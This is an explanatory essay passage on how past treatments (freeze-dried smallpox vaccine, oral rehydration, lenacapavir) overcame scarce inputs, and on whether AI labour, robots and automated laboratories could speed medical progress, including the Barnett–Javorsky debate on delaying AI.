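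The smallpox campaign began by trying to vaccinate nearly everybody. In eastern Nigeria, Bill Foege showed that it worked far better to look for outbreaks and vaccinate the people around them, and *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication* credits Henderson with adopting the idea quickly. This too was a research finding, and it reduced the number of vaccinations needed, but finding the cases took a great many people. In India, more than 100,000 health workers went from house to house. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the programme cost about $300 million in total.

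### Oral rehydration instead of a drip

Cholera and other severe diarrhoea kill mainly by dehydration. A hospital that can replace the lost water and salts through a drip saves more than 99 per cent of cholera patients. But one adult may need many litres of sterile fluid, needles and someone trained to insert them, and epidemics tend to occur where all of these are scarce.

Drinking salt water does not rehydrate a cholera patient, because the sick gut fails to absorb it. Around 1960 physiologists worked out that glucose and sodium cross the gut wall together and that water follows them. Cholera leaves this mechanism intact, so a drink with the right amounts of sugar and salt can replace the fluid a patient loses. Getting the amounts wrong is dangerous. In a 1962 trial in Manila, the solution was too concentrated, and five patients died.

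In 1968 David Nalin and Richard Cash, two American doctors working in Dhaka, had patients drink as much fluid as they were losing. This cut the need for intravenous fluid by about 80 per cent. Patients who arrived in shock still needed a drip at first.

The largest early test of oral rehydration came during the Bangladesh war of 1971. Dilip Mahalanabis was treating cholera in an overcrowded refugee camp in India and was running out of sterile intravenous fluid. His team instead mixed a solution of salt, baking soda and glucose in bulk. It cost a few cents, and patients' relatives, rather than nurses, gave it to them in cups. About 3.6 per cent of more than 3,000 patients died, in camps where the death rate had been as high as 30 per cent. The comparison was not controlled, but the difference is too large for chance to explain.

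Families still had to know about the solution and prepare it correctly. During the 1980s BRAC, a Bangladeshi charity, sent workers to about 12 million households to teach mothers to make it from water, salt and unrefined sugar. BRAC paid its workers according to how much the mothers remembered when someone checked later. Worldwide, diarrhoea killed nearly five million young children a year around 1980 and kills about 440,000 now. Cleaner water, better nutrition and vaccines also contributed to that fall.

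Even so, fewer than half of young children with diarrhoea receive the treatment, more than 50 years after the Dhaka trial. To find out why, Zachary Wagner and colleagues sent actors to more than 2,000 private health providers in two Indian states to describe a sick two-year-old at home, in a study published in *Science* in 2024. When actors said they wanted oral rehydration salts, prescribing rose by 27 percentage points. In other places the researchers made sure the provider had the salts in stock, which made much less difference. They attribute only 6 per cent of the missing prescriptions to the salts being out of stock, and 42 per cent to providers' mistaken belief that patients did not want them, which redesigning the product again would not correct.

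### Lenacapavir, two injections a year

Daily pills that prevent HIV have been available since 2012, and they work well for people who take them. But fewer than four million people use them, while the United Nations target for 2025 was 21.2 million, according to Think Global Health's *Lenacapavir can transform HIV prevention if countries support access*. Some people forget to take the pills, and others fear that a partner or relative will find the pills and assume they have HIV.

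Lenacapavir, made by the US company Gilead, disrupts the protein shell around HIV's genes. It dissolves so slowly under the skin that one set of injections lasts six months. Gilead compared it with daily pills in two large trials. The first enrolled girls and young women in South Africa and Uganda, and the second enrolled mainly men who have sex with men, in seven countries. The table combines results from *FDA-Approved HIV-1 Capsid Inhibition With Lenacapavir* and *Not Today*.

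| Group | People | Infections | Infections per 100 people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, lenacapavir | 2,134 | 0 | 0 |
| First trial, newer daily pill | 2,136 | 39 | 2.02 |
| First trial, older daily pill | 1,068 | 16 | 1.69 |
| First trial, estimate without prevention | – | – | 2.41 |
| Second trial, lenacapavir | 2,183 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Second trial, older daily pill | 1,088 | 9 | 0.93 |
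| Second trial, estimate without prevention | – | – | 2.37 |

In the first trial the pills made little difference because most of the women did not take them regularly, but more than nine in ten came back on time for their injections. *Clinical Recommendation for the Use of Injectable Lenacapavir as HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis* (2025) reports that later follow-up found two infections in the lenacapavir group, one of them in a woman who had stopped the injections. Research had therefore removed the need to remember a daily pill and hide the bottle.

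The drug still had to become affordable. Medical Brief's *Donors enable deal for $40 generic anti-HIV ‘miracle’ drug* gives the US price as $28,000 a year. Donors negotiated a price of $40 a year for generic injections, and the tablets people take when they start cost at most $17 more (Clinton Health Access Initiative (2025)). If women faced the same risk as those in the first trial, about 41 would need injections for a year to prevent one infection, at a cost of roughly $1,700 for the generic. Preventing one infection among people with a tenth of that risk would cost ten times as much, so health services have to find the people who need the drug most.

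Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV, reached poor countries much faster than HIV treatment, which took eight years. Gilead licensed six generic manufacturers eight months before US regulators approved the drug for prevention in June 2025. Zambia's regulator approved it in 12 days (Clinton Health Access Initiative, 2026), and the first African patients got their injections in December 2025. The Global Fund's *Prevention Breakthrough* (2026) calls it the first HIV prevention product to reach rich and poorer countries in the same year, though the Global Fund pays for much of the supply and is describing its own work.

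The number of people taking lenacapavir to prevent HIV has grown more slowly than planners hoped. In late 2024, *The Gears of Lenacapavir for PrEP Rollout* (2024) called one million users in low- and middle-income countries by the end of 2026 a plausible target. Clinton Health Access Initiative's *Lenacapavir and Long-Acting HIV PrEP* (2026) counted about 11,000 by the end of April, when donors had ordered enough for more than 600,000 people for the year. UNAIDS reported that 175,000 people in nine African countries had received the drug by October. South Africa accounts for a large share, with 55,123 people starting in the first three months of its programme (allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026)). The Clinton Health Access Initiative puts the global need at 20 million people a year.

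The first shortage was of lenacapavir itself. The Observer's *HIV jab demand outstrips supply in Uganda, Kenya and Malawi* (2026) reports that deliveries to Kenyan clinics ran out within two or three days. The aidsmap article *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges* reports that Eswatini set aside 10,000 doses so that people who had already started could have their next injection. Generics should ease the shortage, and the first shipment reached Zambia on 25 November 2026.

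At $40 per person, injections for 20 million people would cost $800 million a year, less than 5 per cent of the money available to poorer countries' HIV programmes in 2024. The rest of the service may be harder to pay for. Everyone needs an HIV test before starting, and Mozambique has run short of testing supplies as well as the drug. Visits to Kenyan clinics found that untrained staff were giving injections, records were missing and nobody had answered rumours about infertility (AVAC's *Source of Lenacapavir for PrEP Supply to Early Adopter Countries*).

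Aid cuts have weakened the clinics at the same time. The number of people starting any HIV prevention drug through the US aid programme fell by more than 40 per cent after the cuts (AVAC, 2026). The UN warns that the cuts have left 446,000 fewer people on these drugs (Euronews, 2026), more than twice the number who had received lenacapavir by October.

### When redesign works

In all three cases, researchers knew which input was scarce, and the treatment needed it because of a physical property. The vaccine spoiled in the heat, the drip had to go into a vein, and the pills left the body within days. Researchers could use chemistry or physiology to change those properties. Research on the product could do much less to change a doctor's habits or a clinic's budget, and some treatments, such as organ transplants, have no obvious simpler form.

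| Treatment | Early step | Version that worked | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze-dried smallpox vaccine | First dried vaccines, 1920s | Large-scale method, 1950s | All vaccine in the campaign up to standard by 1973 |
| Oral rehydration | Glucose and sodium mechanism, about 1960 | Dhaka trial, 1968 | National campaigns in the 1980s, still incomplete |
| Lenacapavir | Gilead's first work on the virus's shell, about 2006 | Trial results, 2024 | 175,000 people by October 2026 |

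Working versions of the smallpox vaccine, oral rehydration and lenacapavir took between eight years and about three decades to develop. More research capacity could probably have cut much of that time, especially the long search for a molecule like lenacapavir. Spreading the smallpox vaccine and oral rehydration then took another decade or two, mostly of training, persuasion and fundraising. Lenacapavir's rollout has started faster because Gilead, donors and regulators prepared for it while it was still in trials or under review. Other developers could prepare this way without waiting for better science, if someone agrees to fund it.

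## Using AI to enlarge the scarce inputs

Many of the shortages described so far were partly shortages of labour. Novo Nordisk needed people to build and run filling plants, and Kenyan clinics needed trained staff to give lenacapavir injections. If AI could do this kind of work, it would increase the scarce inputs as well as the number of discoveries, and many of the limits in the economic models would loosen.

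### Workers that factories can make

The Mechanize essay depends on this possibility. Extra machines are useless without workers to run them, and nobody can manufacture more workers. AI would remove that limit because it "scales like capital, yet functions like labor", as Barnett and colleagues put it. They imagine manufacturers making trillions of AI chips and employers using them all over the world.

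This workforce would handle engineering, quality control and administration, and build medical facilities. Barnett and colleagues think the industries AI would build outside medicine matter even more. For example, better machines for printing computer chips might one day make sensors small enough to find and repair damage inside cells.

Mechanize's own business is much narrower: it sells training environments for software automation. The three authors do not expect better software to produce medical breakthroughs directly, but they argue that it will support new industries and economic growth. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model, however, perfect and free software raises national output by only about 2 per cent. AI has to learn to do physical work too if general automation is to help medicine as much as the three authors hope.

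### How fast could factories multiply?

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, August 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI could do all the thinking work that people do and also direct robots. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, assumes no other new technology and no AI smarter than people.

Binder starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for instance, buys electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry uses. Binder replaces the workers with robots and chips, which the economy can produce like any other goods, and calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself. Physical output would then double in about a year, or in well under two years if the calculation includes construction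 time.

Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces. Investing much more would achieve little, since there would be no workers for the extra factories. Binder finds that an automated economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in about five and a half years.

Growth would be slower at first, because there are few capable robots today and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in another two.

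These figures are more useful for some medical shortages than others. The tables describe the industries of 2017, so they can help estimate how soon the world could have ten times as many sterile filling lines, but not how soon it could have an industry that regenerates tissue, which did not exist then. Binder also leaves out doctors, because they aren't needed to make more machines. Patients still need them, and might wait a long time for care in an economy that put most of its output into more machinery.

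#### Robots and the wartime comparison

The case for rapid growth depends on robots being cheap. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a price closer to today's, about $100,000, and estimates six months. At that rate, owners who reinvested everything could double the number of robots they own every six months, if factories could build them that quickly. Both estimates assume a robot that can do a person's job, which today's robots cannot do.

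In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd considers how quickly car factories could switch to making robots. During the Second World War, car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years. The world now makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing about 135 billion kilograms. If the same plants could turn out half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would make roughly a billion a year, and Todd thinks the conversion might take under five years. If car factories could not be converted and robot production doubled every year from today's 10,000 or so, it would take 17 years to reach a billion a year.

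The wartime record is closer to the slower estimate. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up* looked up American combat aircraft production and found that it rose about tenfold in one or two years, then roughly doubled each year. If robot production followed this pattern, it would take 14 or 15 years to reach a billion. Todd accepted that wartime industry had not sustained tenfold annual growth, but he expects advanced AI to speed up construction far beyond any past rate.

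Other readers raised practical objections. Making a billion robots a year might require ten times the world's current lithium production for their batteries. One reader compared a robot to a car driven 20 hours a day, which would need repairs costing more than twice its price every year. Even then, a $10,000 robot would cost only about $3 an hour to own and maintain. Finding enough technicians might be harder than paying for the repairs, unless robots can repair one another.

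In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon machines could run the whole supply chain of mines, power stations and chip factories by themselves. Cotra thinks it will probably happen within ten years, while Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10 per cent. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first robot with human-like abilities and mass use, because robots also have to become cheap, durable and easy to repair. He points to the small robots that deliver lunches on pavements, which seemed to work well six years ago but are still not everywhere.

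Lee also doubts that AI would have all the knowledge it needed. If everyone in the chip industry vanished, he thinks everyone else might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the textbooks, because so much of the work depends on experience that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will profit from training AI on this kind of work, and that a sufficiently capable system could learn the rest by trial and error. Lee's doubts matter less for medicine, which doesn't require AI to be fully independent of people, because people could still do the tasks that robots found hardest.

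They also differ on whether hardware or software is holding robots back. Cotra mostly blames the software. The robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks argues that human touch is so complex that companies lack the sensors to record the data a robot would need to learn from. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* quotes the researcher Chris Paxton disagreeing with him.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) illustrates how long the automation of physical work could lag behind that of mental work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that many things people find easy, such as handling objects, are hard for machines. In the paper's example, growing computing power automates mental work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The gap is long because the example assumes that physical tasks need far more computing. The example is not a forecast, but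 if anything like it happened, factories would remain scarce in medicine for decades after ideas became abundant.

### Laboratories that run experiments

Robots already do some physical work in research. In February, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) announced an automated laboratory built with the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks. Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins with the contents of broken-open cells, in this case bacteria, instead of living cells. In October, the Chinese news report *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) described a Google system called VERID. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) covers the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes materials for batteries and other uses rather than medicines.

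| Laboratory | What it did without people | Reported gain | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | Designed mixtures, tested them, analysed the results and planned the next round | 40% lower cost per gram of protein and 27% more protein per litre | Prepared and loaded chemicals, corrected faulty solutions, improved the DNA and cell extract, ran the final tube tests |
| Google's VERID | Designed molecules, planned and ran tests, changed its design rules after a failed control | A better second round in one screen, with no figure for cost or speed | Reviewed the sequences, checked the plans, supervised the robots |
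| Berkeley's A-Lab | Mixed, baked and measured powders overnight, and used each result to choose the next experiment | About 100 times the speed of a human researcher | Cleared jams and spills, improved the machines, set the direction of research |

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) gives the most detailed account. GPT-5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, tested 29,527 mixtures over six months and cut the cost of a standard test protein from $698 to $422 a gram. About half of the saving came from a cheaper mixture and half from getting more protein out of each litre.

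It is hard to tell how much of this the AI achieved. After the third of six rounds, the staff improved the DNA and the cell extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record, and results jumped in the next round. Smith and colleagues compared the final cost with that record, but a comparison with scientists using the same robots would have shown more clearly what GPT-5 added.

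The robots' own tests were also an imperfect guide. The cheapest mixture made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes that people filled by hand, but only 0.29 grams in the tiny wells the robots used, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid there. Of the six best mixtures, it did worst in the wells. So even for a simple reaction, with no patient or animal involved, a fast test could rank the options differently from a slower one. Scannell and Bosley describe the same problem in drug discovery, and running more tests does not solve it.

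OpenAI argues that the bottleneck in much of life science is "iteration", the repeated cycle of testing an idea and trying again. Automated laboratories should help most where the experiment itself is short. The protein reactions took about 20 hours, yet six rounds took six months, so better automation could probably greatly shorten the rest of each cycle. It could do much less for a year-long mouse study. More robots could run many such studies at once, but each would still take a year.

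*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer at once and at almost no cost. Biomedical tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative, and people may also have to check whether a test measured what it was supposed to. The A-Lab's scientists reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials within days, but later corrected the paper after other researchers questioned whether the materials were new.

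Even so, these laboratories weaken one argument against very fast progress. Benjamin Jones calculated that a tenfold acceleration would require AI to take over roughly half of the tasks human researchers now do. Physical experiments looked like the hardest of these to hand over, but robots have begun to do some of them. Better robots could plausibly do most of the remaining work in the three laboratories, such as loading chemicals and clearing jams.

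### What more labour cannot supply

An invented example shows how much general automation might shorten the time a drug takes to reach patients. Suppose a drug for preventing a slow disease needs two years to set up a trial and recruit people, four years of follow-up, a year of review and four years to build a factory, or 11 years in total. AI and robots might cut set-up and recruitment to six months and the review to one month. If factories became cheap enough, the company could build one during the trial and accept the risk that the drug would fail. Patients would then get the drug after four years and seven months, four years of which would be follow-up.

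That would be a large gain from tasks unrelated to biology. Shortening the follow-up would require better surrogate endpoints or stronger drugs rather than more robots.

Volunteers are scarce in a different way. Most people with common diseases never join a trial, so companies could find many more volunteers by opening sites in towns and countries that now have none. AI could do the paperwork, and people whose jobs it had taken over could train as nurses or trial staff. Binder makes a similar argument about the whole economy: if machines could do all but one task in 20, people could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Retraining people can relieve a shortage of labour, but it can't provide more patients for trials when only 500 people have a disease.

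Legal permission depends on politics. Binder expects competition to defeat most attempts to ban robots, because a state that bans them will see its neighbours grow richer. Some competition of this kind already exists in medicine, since companies can run their early trials in Australia. But a company that wants to sell a drug in the US still needs the FDA's approval, wherever it ran the trials. A permissive country can therefore help companies learn about a drug sooner more easily than it can help them sell it sooner.

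More production also does little to build trust or correct mistaken beliefs, such as those that lead many Indian health providers not to prescribe oral rehydration salts. AI might help by giving patients better advice in their own language, but only if they believe it.

### Barnett and Javorsky

Barnett, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay, and Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, agree that intelligence alone will not cure most diseases, but they reach opposite conclusions about whether governments and companies should hurry to build more powerful AI. Neither is neutral, since Barnett's company profits from the spread of AI agents and Javorsky's institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

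Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends faster AI development mainly because of what it could do for people alive today. One reader suggested developing tools such as AlphaFold faster and large language models more slowly. Barnett replied that AlphaFold will do much less for health than general agents that can replace workers in many jobs, for the reasons given in the Mechanize essay. He thinks the same abilities make general agents both useful and dangerous, so nobody can remove the danger without losing much of the benefit.

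*How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026) argues that medicine already has more brilliant scientists than it can use well. When Javorsky first looked up five-year survival for oesophageal cancer, which killed her father, it was about 20 per cent. Fourteen years later it was 21.9 per cent. She blames the slow progress on poor data, unhelpful incentives, outdated regulation and the time diseases take to develop.

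She wants more money for current AI systems that do specific jobs in medicine, such as predicting which compounds will be toxic or detecting cancer early. She considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, a poor investment for curing cancer. Even if it existed, she writes, factors that "no amount of compute can overcome" would severely limit what it could do for medicine. She also argues that hopes of a cure do not justify the risks of racing to build it.

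Javorsky's summary of the essay lists ten obstacles to remove. She calls validated surrogate measurements the most valuable technical goal in medicine. She also wants better laboratory models, more complete research records, payment that depends on whether patients recover, and provisional approvals that the FDA can withdraw quickly if later trials have poor results.

Some of her evidence is weaker than she suggests. She describes cancer deaths and new drug approvals as largely flat, but US cancer death rates have fallen by about a third since 1991, and approvals have roughly doubled since about 2010. She also cites halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI in 2020, as an example of a good drug that patients cannot get because antibiotics are unprofitable. The economics of antibiotics are poor, but few drugs of any kind reach patients within six years of discovery.

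In *F Cancer*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, gives a better example of an incentive problem, taken from Javorsky's essay. The cancer drug tanespimycin was hard to make and its patent was close to expiring, so further investment was hard to justify. Marcus agrees with most of Javorsky's argument but thinks she underrates the need for better AI. Many drugs work in animals but fail in people because nobody understands human biology well enough, and he thinks beating cancer will take AI that reasons much better about chemistry and biology. On that view, intelligence is one of several bottlenecks, and removing the others would make intelligence more valuable.

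#### What each argument needs

Barnett's argument depends on general agents doing physical work, or at least organising it well enough for industry to grow much faster. It also depends on the missing industries being the main thing holding medicine back. This second condition is less likely to hold for ordinary drugs than for nanomedicine or tissue regeneration, so specialised tools such as AlphaFold could achieve more than he allows.

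Javorsky's argument holds only if people can reform medicine's institutions without more powerful AI and such AI would help little with the reforms. The second condition is doubtful, because capable agents could do much of the data-gathering that took SABRE years in its work on bone density. Better AI might also help with several other items on her list, such as laboratory models, though it would do less to change how insurers pay for drugs.

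She also compares the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion that she expects private investors to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. But investors who gave up on data centres would not necessarily put their money into cancer research, and a government could double the institute's budget without slowing AI.

The automated laboratories complicate her distinction between specialised tools and general ones. Ginkgo's laboratory ran on GPT-5, which can also write essays and software. This supports Barnett's claim that general systems are useful for research. But GPT-5 is far from superintelligent, and a limit on more powerful future models would not have stopped that laboratory from running.

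### What a delay would cost

People who want faster AI development often argue that every year of delay leads to more deaths. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, an interview with Javorsky, summarises the charge that if superintelligence could cure cancer, anyone who slowed it down would in effect be letting people die.

Barnett writes that a decade of delay would mean nearly a billion deaths from disease and ageing that AI might have prevented. About 60 million people now die each year from all causes, or 600 million in a decade, so his figure is too high even if AI eventually prevented every death, unless the delay came later in the century, when more people will be old.

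He does not oppose all delay. He would accept one year if it cut the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not ten years for a cut of one point. A simple formula, which Barnett does not use, gives the same answers. A delay breaks even when

r × N = d × T

r is the cut in the probability of extinction, N is the number of people alive (about 8 billion), T is the length of the delay in years, and d is the number of deaths a year that AI would eventually prevent. A ten-percentage-point cut saves 800 million lives on average, far more than one year's deaths. A one-point cut saves 80 million, far fewer than a decade's deaths if AI could prevent nearly all of them.

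| Share of all deaths that AI would eventually prevent | Lives lost through a ten-year delay | Cut in extinction risk that would balance them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 600 million | 7.5 percentage points |
| Half | 300 million | 3.8 percentage points |
| A tenth | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |
| A hundredth | 6 million | 0.08 percentage points |

If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of deaths, the conclusion of Barnett's second example reverses, because a one-percentage-point cut in risk then outweighs the lives lost.

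Delaying AI can cause as many deaths when trials and delivery are slow as when they are fast. Suppose AI leads to treatments that save 10 million lives a year, but only 20 years after it arrives. If AI comes ten years late and every later step has to wait for it, the treatments also come ten years late, and 100 million people die who would have lived. The total would be the same if the treatments followed AI immediately, although the deaths would come sooner.

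Delaying AI does less harm when the other steps can go ahead without it. If a treatment needs both a more capable AI and a reform that will take 15 years anyway, it will arrive no later if the AI takes ten years instead of five. Javorsky's view of medicine implies many cases like this, provided that somebody is working on the reforms and that AI would not speed them up. Barnett's view implies few, because the missing industries can't be built until AI supplies the labour. The harm from delay would therefore vary by disease, from high for a treatment that needs factories only robots could build in time to low for one that is waiting for an insurer to pay.

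The formula counts only people alive today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that extinction would also prevent an enormous number of future lives, so even a tiny cut in the risk would justify a long delay. Barnett answers that AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably build their own civilisation, so the loss would fall mainly on the people alive at the time. Readers who do not think such a civilisation could replace future people will accept much longer delays than he would.

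Barnett also thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that waiting would barely reduce the risk, since planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through use. If he is right, r is close to zero, and even a small medical benefit would be enough reason not to delay.
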